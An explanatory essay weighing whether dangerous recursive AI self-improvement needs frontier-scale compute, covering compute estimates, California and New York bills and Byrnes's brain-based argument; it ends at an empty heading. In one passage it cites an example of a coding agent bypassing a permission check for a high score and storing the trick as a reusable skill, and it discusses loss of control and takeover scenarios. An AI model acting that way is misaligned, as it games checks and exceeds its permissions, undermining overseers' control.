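# Does dangerous recursive self-improvement of AI require frontier-scale compute?

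## What the question asks: kinds of self-improvement and kinds of compute

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system then carries out the next round of improvement. Some enacted and proposed rules on it are frontier-only rules, which apply only to developers above a high threshold for training compute, spending, revenue or capability. These rules are enough only if the danger cannot arise anywhere else.

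Compute means computing power. Frontier-scale compute is the amount that only the few largest AI developers have for training, experiments and running models. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development rather than to serving customers.

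### From Good's argument to present usage

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the underlying idea in 1965, in a passage that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reproduces. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

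Two gaps in this argument matter for the dispute about compute. Good started with a machine that already surpasses every person at every intellectual task, so his argument doesn't establish what would happen with a system that is only good at programming. He also left out the resources needed to design a better machine, including the chips needed to test whether the design works.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term recursive self-improvement, set the starting point lower, at a "seed AI", a system just capable enough to improve itself and so start the process. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the idea from Good through Yudkowsky to today's AI companies and asks what exactly the "self" is.

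Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. Under the broader definition, the process is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the same article that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the stricter definition, an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company expects such a system only if present trends go far enough and there is "enough compute". Many degrees of partial automation fall between the two definitions. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its model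 research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

Legislators who want to ban recursive self-improvement need to define it. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica doubts that anyone could say what a ban prohibits without a clear definition.

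### Improving a system and improving the improver

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of self-improvement. Local improvement changes an AI's behavior within one task and has no effect on later tasks. Persistent adaptation carries the change into later work. Recursive development changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future changes. A cook does the first by adding salt to one soup, the second by writing the amount into the recipe, and the third by changing how the kitchen tests new recipes, which may improve every later dish.

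In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly distinguished weak self-improvement, which optimizes within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, from strong self-improvement, which increases a system's ability to improve itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes this classification, no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong form by July 2026.

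Whether self-improvement levels off depends on the gain ratio, which is the size of one round's improvement divided by the previous round's. If the first round adds 10 points to a score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the ratio is 0.5 and the total gain can never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points. If the ratio stays at one or more, growth continues until some outside limit stops it. Improving the improver should raise the ratio, but not necessarily to one.

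Every loop also needs someone or something to verify that a proposed change is an improvement, usually by running the changed system on a set of tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all study what it calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external test. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a similar pattern after examining 45 systems more closely. Of these, 69% check their progress against something a machine can score, such as a test suite, and the program that proposes the changes almost always stays fixed.

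Exceptions include STOP, a program that *Dalek* (2026) describes as a minimal case of recursion. STOP first improves other programs against a numerical goal, then receives its own code as the program to improve. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a way to test whether such a step achieves anything. Researchers run the process twice on the same budget, once with the improver free to change and once with the original improver frozen while the rest of the system keeps improving. If the first run ends up ahead, revising the improver helped. A benchmark score that rises over many rounds does not show this, since a fixed improver can produce one too.

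### Three layers of a system

Salvaggio's question about the "self" has a fairly concrete answer in current systems. An AI agent consists of a base model, which is a trained neural network, and a scaffold (sometimes called a "harness"), which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent. The base model's knowledge is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. A change can be made in three places.

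The scaffold is the easiest layer to change because it is ordinary text and code. A programmer changes it by telling a coding assistant to always run the tests before handing over its work, and an agent can write such an instruction for itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites its own scaffold code.

Further training changes the weights of an existing model. For example, a law firm might take an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain) and train it on ten years of its own contracts. The resulting model is different but inherits nearly everything from the original. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that both edits its scaffold and updates the model's weights.

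The third possibility is to train a new model from scratch, starting with random numbers and using a large part of the world's digital text. Companies have usually done this when they replace the model behind a chatbot with a new generation. In 2025 Forethought estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months, and noted that further training of an existing model takes much less time.

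How far a self-improvement loop can go may depend on which layer of the system it changes. In the theoretical model of *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), the frozen base model limits how much rewriting the scaffold can help, while training can raise that limit. The paper distinguishes both from giving the same system more computing time per task, which only lets it search more thoroughly through what it can already do. An inspector who checks only whether the weights have changed will miss a rewritten scaffold.

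Gong and colleagues write the lasting state of a self-improving system as S = (B, A, θ), where θ is the weights, A is the agent's stored skills, tools and workflows, and B is the hardware it runs on. Forethought describes loops that improve hardware, in which AI designs better chips or robots build more of them. But producing a new chip design in existing factories takes many months, and building new factories takes years, so no small group will run such a loop unnoticed. The dispute over small actors is therefore about software. The extreme case of software self-improvement is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

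### Four amounts of compute

Claims about how much compute self-improvement needs often refer to different kinds of compute. The first is the compute used to train the base model, measured as the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, in the training run. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that this figure includes the later training by reinforcement learning, and considers it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

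Experiment compute is the compute researchers use to test ideas, as opposed to the compute used for final training runs or serving users. Outsiders probably underrate it most. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the much smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest includes synthetic training data and unreleased models as well as experiments. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap in actual operations is smaller. How much of this compute a developer could save by having AI workers think harder about which experiments to run depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to research can replace another.

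Running the agents that do the improving also takes compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company would use 5–10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Anthropic has estimated its actual use of compute for a slightly different category, AI-driven research and development, which took about 12% of its AI research compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

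The last amount is the compute used in the successor's final training run, if there is one. Epoch AI, the research group behind Denain and Wu's estimates, counts only the run that produced the released version, not the "derisking runs" that prepare for it. Denain and Wu note that people discussing compute thresholds often mean only this final run.

Which bills fall due depends on the layer.

| What changes | Training of the base model | Experiments | Running the agents | Final run of a successor |
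|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Already paid, often by someone else | Trial runs of the edited agent | Yes | None |
| Weights of an existing model | Already paid, often by someone else | Short training trials | Yes | Short |
| New model from scratch | Already paid, for the model that does the research | Many training trials, some of them large | Yes | Full |

One of Anthropic's own projects shows how far the bills can diverge. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and the best possible result in a week. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work and for about $18,000 of compute. (The method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Nor was it recursive, since the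 agents did not improve themselves.)

By the running bill this is within reach of almost any laboratory. The model behind the agents is another matter. Denain and Wu convert training compute into money with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $120 million to $560 million on the chip they assume for the Chinese companies, at 15–35% utilization and $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. Anthropic uses other chips at other prices, and many of its models needed less compute, but even a tenth of the lower figure is over 600 times what the agents spent. Anyone who rents a model or downloads an open-weight one benefits from that spending without having to raise the money.

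### What "dangerous" can mean

The fear is often loss of human control. Anthropic describes how the rare misbehavior of present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Kaplan concludes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* calls for guidance before "we begin to lose meaningful control". Misbehavior can compound without a large cluster. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a coding agent gets around a permission check, earns a high score for the task and stores the trick as a reusable skill, and a model later trained on its work may pick up the same habit. How much damage an uncontrolled system could do depends on its abilities, which may in turn depend on compute.

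A loop can also be dangerous while people control it, if it quickly produces harmful abilities and those people mean harm. Computer security is the obvious example. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a defensive project. An attacker who used a loop to raise a weaker model to that level could do harm without being ahead of anyone, although defenders who reached that level first would have had time to fix some of the vulnerabilities.

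A decisive lead for one actor, by contrast, depends on relative position. Anthropic warns that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, and Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to concentrate power among those who own the chips and algorithms. To gain a decisive lead, a small group would have to overtake developers who can run the same loop on far more hardware, unless a rule has made those developers stop. So a frontier-only rule might be adequate against one of these dangers but not another.

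### The question in precise form

Can an actor without frontier-scale compute start with a model it can download or rent and run a loop in which improvements last and make later rounds more productive? If so, can the actor carry the loop far enough that people lose control of the system, the system gains seriously harmful abilities, or its owner gains a decisive lead?

Under this wording, compute that someone else used to train the base model does not count as the actor's own. If it did, any loop built on a large developer's model would "require" frontier-scale compute by definition, and the answer would be useless to anyone deciding whom a rule should bind. The wording also sets no date, and open-weight models may be too weak to start such a loop today but strong enough next year. Much therefore depends on the catch-up lag, the time between a capability first appearing at a leading developer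 and its appearing in an open-weight model.

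## The view that rules for the largest developers are enough

Anyone who drafts a rule against dangerous self-improvement has to decide whom it should bind, and on one view a handful of companies is enough. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes close to this view. It covers only a few well-resourced developers because, in the group's judgment, the most important risks are concentrated there. Many people who support narrow laws claim less. They may see such a law as a first step, or as the most that a legislature will pass. But narrow laws are enough to prevent dangerous self-improvement only if an argument like this one is sound:

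1. A loop that keeps itself going needs a model that can do leading AI research.
2. Models of that kind appear first inside a few companies.
3. To turn such a model into runaway progress, someone must run very many AI researchers and very many experiments at once.
4. Only those few companies have the compute to do so.
5. Rules that bind those companies therefore cover the danger.

### Why the loop would start at a leading company

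A much weaker system can already improve itself in small ways by editing its own scaffold, but people who hold this view expect such gains to run out. An agent that learns to run its tests before handing over its work will make fewer mistakes, but it can learn that lesson only once. After the easy fixes, further improvement requires finding better ways to train models, which is the job of the best human researchers at the leading companies. If a system cannot do their work, its gain ratio will fall below one and its progress will level off.

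Systems that can do this work will presumably appear first at the companies that spend the most on building them, some time before the public sees them. ARI cites evidence that models used inside a company can become dangerously capable before they go on sale. Its blueprint therefore treats internal use as deployment. Covered developers would report confidentially to the federal government on how far they have automated their own AI research, both every quarter and within four business days of any material change. A check at release would come too late, since a company could run a self-improvement loop for months without releasing anything.

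Speed is what makes the loop dangerous in this account. Josh Becker, a California state senator who has introduced one of the bills described below, fears "an explosive growth in capabilities" that people could no longer control, as Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports. A few dozen agents on a rented server may well manage to improve one another, but if each round takes them a year, people have time to notice and respond. An explosion requires many agents working on different problems at once. They also need somewhere to test their ideas, most of which will fail. (How far a shortage of compute slows research is a matter of wide disagreement.)

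The leading companies also have the strongest reasons to be careless. At the press conference for Becker's bill, described in White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Becker blamed a race among developers for progress that outpaces safety checks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said there that companies neglect basic safety practices because they are unwilling to risk falling behind. A university group that is already years behind does not face that pressure.

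### Why a fixed stock of chips favors large owners

A software intelligence explosion needs no new chips, but it may still require a large existing stock. A company with a million chips can do far more with better software than a group with eight.

Suppose a team of agents finds a way to run each agent on half the computing power. A company with room for 500,000 agents now has room for a million, and a group with room for 80 now has room for 160. Both have doubled their workforce, so the ratio between them hasn't changed. But the company can search for the next doubling much faster. Improvements tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and 160 agents may need years for a search that a million finish in weeks. Many of the million will duplicate one another's work, but even if the company progresses only a hundred times as fast as the small group, the group would need more than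 eight years to match one month of the company's progress.

The company also starts with a better model, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone to release one. A small group could copy improvements that the company publishes or fails to keep secret, but the recursive self-improvement would have begun at the company, where the rules already apply.

### How many AI researchers a developer can run

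The claim that only a few companies can run enough AI researchers is open to a rough check. The number of agents that can work at the same time is:

agents = chips × share of chips running agents × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

A token is a short piece of text, on average slightly shorter than a word. None of the four quantities is public for any leading developer, so the figures below are assumptions chosen to give the right order of magnitude.

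Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $3 per chip-hour, the top of Denain and Wu's price range, that would buy about 3.3 billion chip-hours, enough to run 1.5 million chips continuously for the quarter's roughly 2,200 hours. Some of the money went to other things, so one million chips is a safer estimate.

**Share.** AI 2027's projection of 5–10% for running AI researchers gives 50,000 to 100,000 chips.

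To produce one token, a model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second might reach 10% of that peak in this kind of work, or 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed, it would produce 10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 500 tokens per second.

**Tokens per agent.** If each agent writes 50 tokens per second, one chip serves ten agents.

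The company can therefore run between 500,000 and one million AI researchers at once. That is 6,250 to 12,500 times as many as a single eight-chip server, which can run 80 if it does nothing else.

The numbers of agents could easily be off by several times. A model twice as large would halve them, and agents that keep long documents in memory take up more of each chip. But these errors affect both sides equally, so the ratio is more reliable than either number. A group that chose a smaller model could run more agents on its server, but they would be less capable.

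Eighty agents are still a sizable research staff. Working around the clock, they put in 13,440 hours a week, as much as 336 people working 40 hours each. They would finish the 800 hours of work in Anthropic's supervision project in ten hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. If AI research consisted only of thinking and writing code, many universities and startups could afford a great deal of it, and the fourth premise would be weak.

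The case for this view is much stronger on experiments. AI 2027 projects that a leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, which is 350,000 of the million chips. The small group has to run its experiments on the same eight chips as its agents. If it keeps one chip for ten agents, it has seven left for experiments. Suppose it tests a new training method in a trial run of 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. With the chips at 35% of their peak speed, the trial would take 47 days. At the same speed, the company could run 1,000 such trials at once on 350 chips each and finish them all in 23 hours.

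So the premise depends on what the agents have to test. If trials a thousand times smaller are enough to identify useful ideas, the group's seven chips can run about 20 such trials a day.

### Whom the rules bind

California, New York and several groups of campaigners have all drawn a line around the largest developers, but they measure size differently.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Who has the heaviest duties |
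|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law since 2025 | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, affiliates included |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal for a federal law | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year | The same |
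| AI Futures Project's options | Tentative proposals for US rules | Companies working on models above a chosen level of capability | The same |
| California AB 1 | Bill introduced December 7, 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| California SB 27 | Bill introduced December 7, 2026 | Large frontier developers, reportedly the five fastest-moving laboratories | The same |

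SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. The test in the table comes from Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, which adds that most of the duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. The compute count includes fine-tuning, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, so a developer cannot stay under the compute threshold by leaving out the later stages of training. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

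The reasons for the revenue threshold may be good, but they don't bear on how much compute a dangerous self-improvement loop needs. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a test of $100 million in annual revenue to the bill to avoid burdening smaller startups. According to a later analysis by the same committee, legislators then raised the figure to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold, both to meet opponents' concerns.

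Revenue is also an odd measure if compute is what matters. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors could run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers without any revenue. Such a laboratory would face only SB 53's lighter duties, and only once it had begun a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

AB 1 would fix this. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced it as an amendment to SB 53. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), some duties would apply to every frontier developer. The heaviest, including having state-assigned evaluators work inside the company, would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. That threshold comes closer to the fourth premise, because research spending pays for agents and experiments.

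In *RTFB*, a post on both new California bills, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that AB 1 lowers the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Under Denain and Wu's formula and their assumptions for Chinese companies, a training run of that size costs about $12 million to $56 million, a tenth of the cost at the old threshold. The bill's lighter duties would therefore apply well beyond the richest companies, as Washenko (2026) also notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, which fits the idea that a self-improvement loop would start before release.

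ARI's blueprint covers only developers that meet both a compute test and a spending test. At present nearly the same developers meet each test, since by the same formula a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs at least $120 million. As computing gets cheaper, meeting the compute test will no longer mean meeting the spending test. A company that could train such a model for $60 million, and spent little on other training that year, would fall outside the blueprint.

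A company just under the threshold of $100 million a year could rent about 3,800 chips around the clock at $3 per chip-hour. It could run about 38,000 agents if it used all of those chips for them, or 3,800 agents if it used 10%, leaving the rest for experiments. It would have far fewer chips than the largest developers but hundreds of times more than the eight-chip server. Comparing a million chips with eight makes the fourth premise look safer than it is, because the developers that matter most for the argument are those just under the threshold.

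SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the only California measure in the table that would directly limit how fast the largest developers can go. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of compute that companies devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office could impose such limits only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. The Data Governance Signal article describes those covered only as large frontier developers, so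 five may be Becker's estimate of how many companies meet the definition.

Unlike a ban, a cap on the share of compute used for self-improvement would let a large company continue that work. Under a 10% cap, a company with a million chips could still use 100,000 of them, 26 times as many as a company with 3,800 chips has in total. The large company would stay far ahead, and the smaller one could not easily gain a decisive lead while the cap slowed its rival.

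A full pause would remove that protection, because the largest developers would stop advancing while everyone outside the rule continued. Supporters of this view rely partly on the size of the largest developers to make everyone else harmless, but the more tightly a rule restricts those developers, the less supporters can rely on their lead.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, has an answer to part of this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for slowing the leading US companies:

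- The government could order a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
- It could set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, with few exceptions.
- It could let companies automate AI research only with older models, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
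- It could set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors judge whether each company stays below it.

Under the second option, a company with a million chips would have at most 50,000 left for everything else, including research to make its models more capable. That is still enough for 6,250 eight-chip servers. The third option directly addresses the second premise. It lets the largest companies keep their compute but holds back the models that would be the best researchers.

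Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have less advanced algorithms to steal and less capable US models to distill, which means training their own models on the US models' outputs. The same would be true of a small group that builds on other people's models. A rule on the leaders would therefore also slow followers if they depend on the leaders, but would give them time to catch up if they can find the next improvements themselves. The AI Futures Project does not treat US rules as sufficient in the long run, and recommends moving to international limits if possible, the earlier the better.

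### Sparing universities and small firms

The second reason for narrow rules is that broader ones would burden everyone else. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford a compliance department, but a university laboratory with one server can't spare a person for compliance, and would learn little from it if its models are far from dangerous. Bauer-Kahan's office justifies the spending threshold in AB 1 partly by saying that companies above it have the resources to meet the strongest requirements.

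The duties in the new bills are demanding. AB 1 would require a developer to report certain incidents to the state within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. SB 27 would require monthly reports on how a company divides its compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. Data Governance Signal points out that companies would need reliable internal records of how they allocate compute. A group of twenty students sharing a few chips might spend more time keeping such records than running some of its experiments.

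SB 53 would even give academic researchers more compute. PolicyRisk describes the law's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research that the state hopes to place at the University of California. A consortium has until January 1, 2027, to report on the plan, which goes ahead only if the legislature funds it. A law that treated every cluster owner as a possible source of runaway self-improvement would fit poorly with a plan to build a cluster for universities.

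Critics often object that safety rules protect large companies from competition. Mowshowitz expects the same objection to AB 1 and SB 27, but replies that both bills place meaningful restrictions only on the leading laboratories, which would put those laboratories at a disadvantage.

The cost of regulating small groups can justify a narrow rule even if the five-step argument fails. Suppose that small groups pose a tenth of the total danger and that regulating them would cost more than regulating everyone else combined. A legislature could sensibly leave them out, but it would be accepting the remaining danger to avoid the cost, which is different from claiming that the rule covers the danger.

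### What supporters concede about compute lines

Several supporters accept that a fixed compute threshold will not keep matching the same level of capability. ARI calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, because better algorithms may eventually let developers match today's leading models with less training. Under its blueprint, the regulator would review the threshold at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. The AI Futures Project already defines its target by capability.

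A fixed compute threshold can also come to cover too many developers. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raises the concern that, as computing improves and investment continues, more models could cross SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, including models from companies that legislators did not have in mind. At the same time, models below the threshold may become capable of research that once required a model above it. By Kaplan's figure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not count as frontier models under SB 53, although Anthropic needs to have trained only one model above the threshold for the law to cover it.

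Supporters can defend the more modest claim that the rules cover the danger for now, and that legislators can widen them through regular revision as smaller developers catch up. Mowshowitz makes this kind of case for SB 27. He thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and supports a bill he would have considered too risky a year earlier.

How well such rules work depends on how quickly the threshold for coverage can change. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power while narrowing the bill, so changing the threshold now requires a new law. Instead, the state's technology department must send legislators recommendations every year.

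## The view that self-improvement can take hold outside the largest developers

A group with eight chips could be dangerous without overtaking a company with a million, if it built something harmful or something it couldn't control before anyone stopped it. Critics of frontier-only rules give three reasons for thinking a small group could do this. They often treat the three as a single argument, although any one of them could be true while the other two are false.

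- Anyone can download a finished model, so a small group doesn't have to pay for the expensive training.
- Better algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute that a given ability requires.
- An undiscovered kind of algorithm might need very little compute from the start.

The number of small groups adds to the worry. If 10,000 of them each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance per year of starting a dangerous loop, the probability that at least one would succeed in a given year would be about 63%. The chances aren't independent, because if a loop can't work on a small budget, all 10,000 groups will fail. But if it can, a rule that covers five companies will miss nearly everyone who might try it.

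### Downloading a model that someone else paid for

Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By Denain and Wu's formula, the DeepSeek run would have cost roughly $5 million to $22 million. A group that downloads the model pays only for its own chips, electricity and experiments.

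Both training runs are also at least twenty times smaller than SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A group that only rewrites the scaffold around a downloaded model trains nothing, so a law that applies to people who have trained a large model doesn't cover it.

A developer that rents out access to a model can watch for suspicious use and cut a customer off, and a frontier-only rule can require it to do so. But nobody can withdraw published weights once thousands of people have copied them. A rule for developers could therefore help only before the weights are published, and it would have to cover whoever publishes them, in any country.

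This argument needs the published model to be good enough at AI research to find improvements by itself. The improvements also have to keep coming. If a better scaffold isn't enough for that, the group must retrain the model too, and must be able to tell from small trials which changes help. (What published loops have cost is a separate matter, and the sums are often small.)

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop AI development before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate it. After that, they say, limits on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control how people run models, which would take more invasive measures.

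### Better algorithms lower the bar

A small developer may eventually be able to train a dangerous model itself rather than download one. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

If the hardware needed for a given job shrinks threefold each year, a job that now needs sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, would need less than one after three years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so sixteen of them match 48 to 160 home computers. At the same rate, the job would fit on a single home computer in about three and a half to four and a half years. Inspecting data centers would then be insufficient, and Scher and colleagues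 doubt that monitoring home computers would be feasible or desirable.

Some progress comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Regulators have time to see a threshold becoming obsolete when compute needs fall steadily, but may have almost none when the drop is sudden.

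A discovery that makes training cheaper helps small groups only if they learn of it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but a company that keeps its next big discovery secret lowers only its own costs. Cheaper training also doesn't let a small group overtake larger developers, so it matters mainly for dangers that don't depend on being ahead, such as attacks on software.

People who accept this argument can ask for a threshold that falls every year or two, much as ARI proposes regular reviews. They can also try to slow the research that makes the threshold obsolete, and MIRI wants to do both.

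### A new kind of algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the first of two LessWrong essays, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly and on very little hardware. Superintelligent here means far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Most people in the field dismiss this scenario.

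Byrnes expects someone to find a different learning algorithm, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that would make this kind of self-improvement possible. He doesn't expect it from large language models, because he thinks they get their power almost entirely from imitating human text. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet without modification it let people go from living on the savannah to inventing farming, computers and rockets. Nobody has found the algorithm yet, but Byrnes gives this little weight because, he argues, good ideas such as putting wheels on suitcases can go unnoticed for a long time.

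He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that means 2 × 10²² or less. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. He thinks that once the new approach shows any real promise, superintelligence will be at most about 30 person-years of work away, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train such a system.

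Recursive self-improvement plays only a small part in Byrnes's scenario. He thinks it could shorten the last stretch of development, but that a system able to do excellent AI research will already have passed the critical point. If he is right, rules that apply only at the frontier fail even if no small group ever gets a self-improvement loop to work. His argument also doesn't depend on the steady efficiency gains that worry MIRI. In a note added in July 2026, he calls the usual account of those gains somewhat misleading and attributes them to features of language models that a brain-like system would not share.

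He thinks the new approach is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* likewise rejects the idea that AI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm. The wait depends on how new the paradigm has to be, and some recent landmarks came only a few years apart: the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024.

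### The comparison with the brain

The hardware estimate goes back to an earlier post by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). It starts from a count of events in the brain:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second

Byrnes treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound on the computing power needed to run a human-level AI at human speed. A high-end gaming card of 2023 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, and he gave a 75% chance that a PC with one such card could run such an AI. A more cautious report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Both estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

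Running such a system is easier than training it. If the card is only about as fast as the brain, a system that learned as people do would take about as long as a person to reach adult ability. Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, which at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second comes to 10²³ FLOP, five times the upper limit in Byrnes's essay. Byrnes gets from decades to weeks by assuming that the system learns at least a hundred times faster than a person, through faster processing, parallel learning and the removal of human inefficiencies. That assumption may be right, but the brain comparison alone doesn't establish it.

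*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same comparison. It puts thirty years of brain activity at 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and points out that neural networks trained with that much compute already capture much of human intelligence, though not all. On this reading, the brain doesn't show that researchers have missed a way to cut compute a thousandfold. The essay adds that a count of FLOP leaves out the large amount of data a brain moves in and out of memory. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post makes the related objection that few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, and that graphics cards, which are fastest on dense blocks of numbers, run such circuits very differently.

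### Why a large cluster might get there first

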